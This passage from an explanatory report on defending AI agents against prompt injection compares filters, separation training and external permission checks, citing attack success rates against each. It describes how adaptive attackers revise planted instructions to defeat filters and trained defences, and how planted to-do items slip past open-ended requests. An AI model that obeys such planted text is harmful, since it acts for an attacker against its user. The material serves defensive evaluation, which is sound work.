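*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters that remove suspected instructions from a tool's output before an agent reads it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set. An automated attacker then revised its planted text over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked, and succeeded in 28.0% of cases. The success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI.

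Filters can also remove text the agent needs. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. A filter strict enough to catch unfamiliar attacks may therefore make the agent much less useful.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request left the action open. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified the action completely, such as changing an address to one given in the request. The rate was 54.2% where the request was open-ended, such as carrying out whatever is on a to-do list. If the user has asked the agent to follow a document, a planted item may look no different from a genuine one. A filter then has no conflict to detect, even if the agent attends closely to the user's request.

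### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Developers can instead train a model to follow instructions in one part of its input and treat the rest as data. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this with examples of prompt injection. In principle, this training should work better than marking alone, because the model learns what the boundary means rather than inferring it from an instruction.

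Adaptive attackers defeated this training too. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its developers had reported on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so these results show what is possible rather than how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

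*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no training can guarantee a boundary inside the model, so developers have to enforce one outside it. The paper is right that training can't guarantee a boundary, but it may understate what changes to the model can achieve. Shilov and colleagues' learned gates, which rely on trusted labels from outside the model, stopped most automated attacks, but not attackers with access to the model's internals.

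### Enforcing permission limits outside the model

An external permission limit is software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. For the email assistant, it could block any message to an address outside the company. The check would work the same way whether the model had overlooked the rule, followed a planted line or lost the rule in a summary.

Simple limits apply the same rule to every action, but more flexible systems vary the rule by task or by where the data came from. Progent checks each tool call against a set of privilege rules, which a language model can write for the task. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, then checks both before a tool runs. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. In all three, ordinary software makes the final check instead of a language model that an attacker could manipulate.

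Narisetty and colleagues collected results that developers reported on fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL allowed no attacks of the kind it was designed to stop and completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues give no comparable headline figure for FIDES.

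They then tested Progent themselves on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small result because it comes from a weak model and one handwritten attack template.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test. The table shows how often their adaptive attacker succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and how much performance on ordinary work fell.

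| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.4% | – |
| PIGuard | Filters tool outputs | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool outputs | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 7.7% | Up to 7 points |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 6.4% | 18 points |

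CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Its developers reported a better result, with 77% of tasks completed against 84% without CaMeL, but they used OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. ROPE, which traces where the details of an action came from, also did well and reduced task completion by at most 7 points, though several of the researchers behind it also created the benchmark.

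The success rates are best treated as minimums, because the attacker had only six rounds per target and an earlier attack method did better against DRIFT. Nasr and colleagues, who allowed a much longer search and gave the attacker feedback from the filter, reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard. Permission limits have not yet been tested this hard across several systems, but attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, however much of the task the user had left open. DRIFT and Progent achieved this partly by limiting the agent to read-only tools when the user had not specified an action, which may also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

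These systems also depend on correct labels and rules. If an employee pastes a supplier's message into a request, the software may treat the supplier's text as trusted. A badly written policy may permit a harmful action. Permission checks also do not stop the agent from writing a false summary, and they do little against a jailbreak in an ordinary chat, where the harm is in the answer and there may be no action to block.

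### Accidents and attackers

If pinning prevents nearly all violations in normal work, a company has solved most of its problem with accidents, because accidents don't adapt to the remedy. Pinning may still not be secure against an attacker, who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred.

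Pinning, recitation, reminders and careful document selection therefore mainly help against accidental failures. Chunked detection also helps when someone hides one harmful passage in a long text, but an attacker may be able to spread the harm across chunks. Marking, repetition and trained separation can stop simple attacks, but strong adaptive attacks have defeated all three. External permission limits have the best evidence of resisting an adversary, provided that the harm comes from an action and the limits are set correctly.

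The email assistant could use both kinds of remedy. A permission check would stop the contract from leaving the company even if the assistant tried to send it. A pinned copy of the rule would still help, because the assistant could then explain the restriction to the employee and route the contract internally instead of repeatedly trying to send an email that the software will block.
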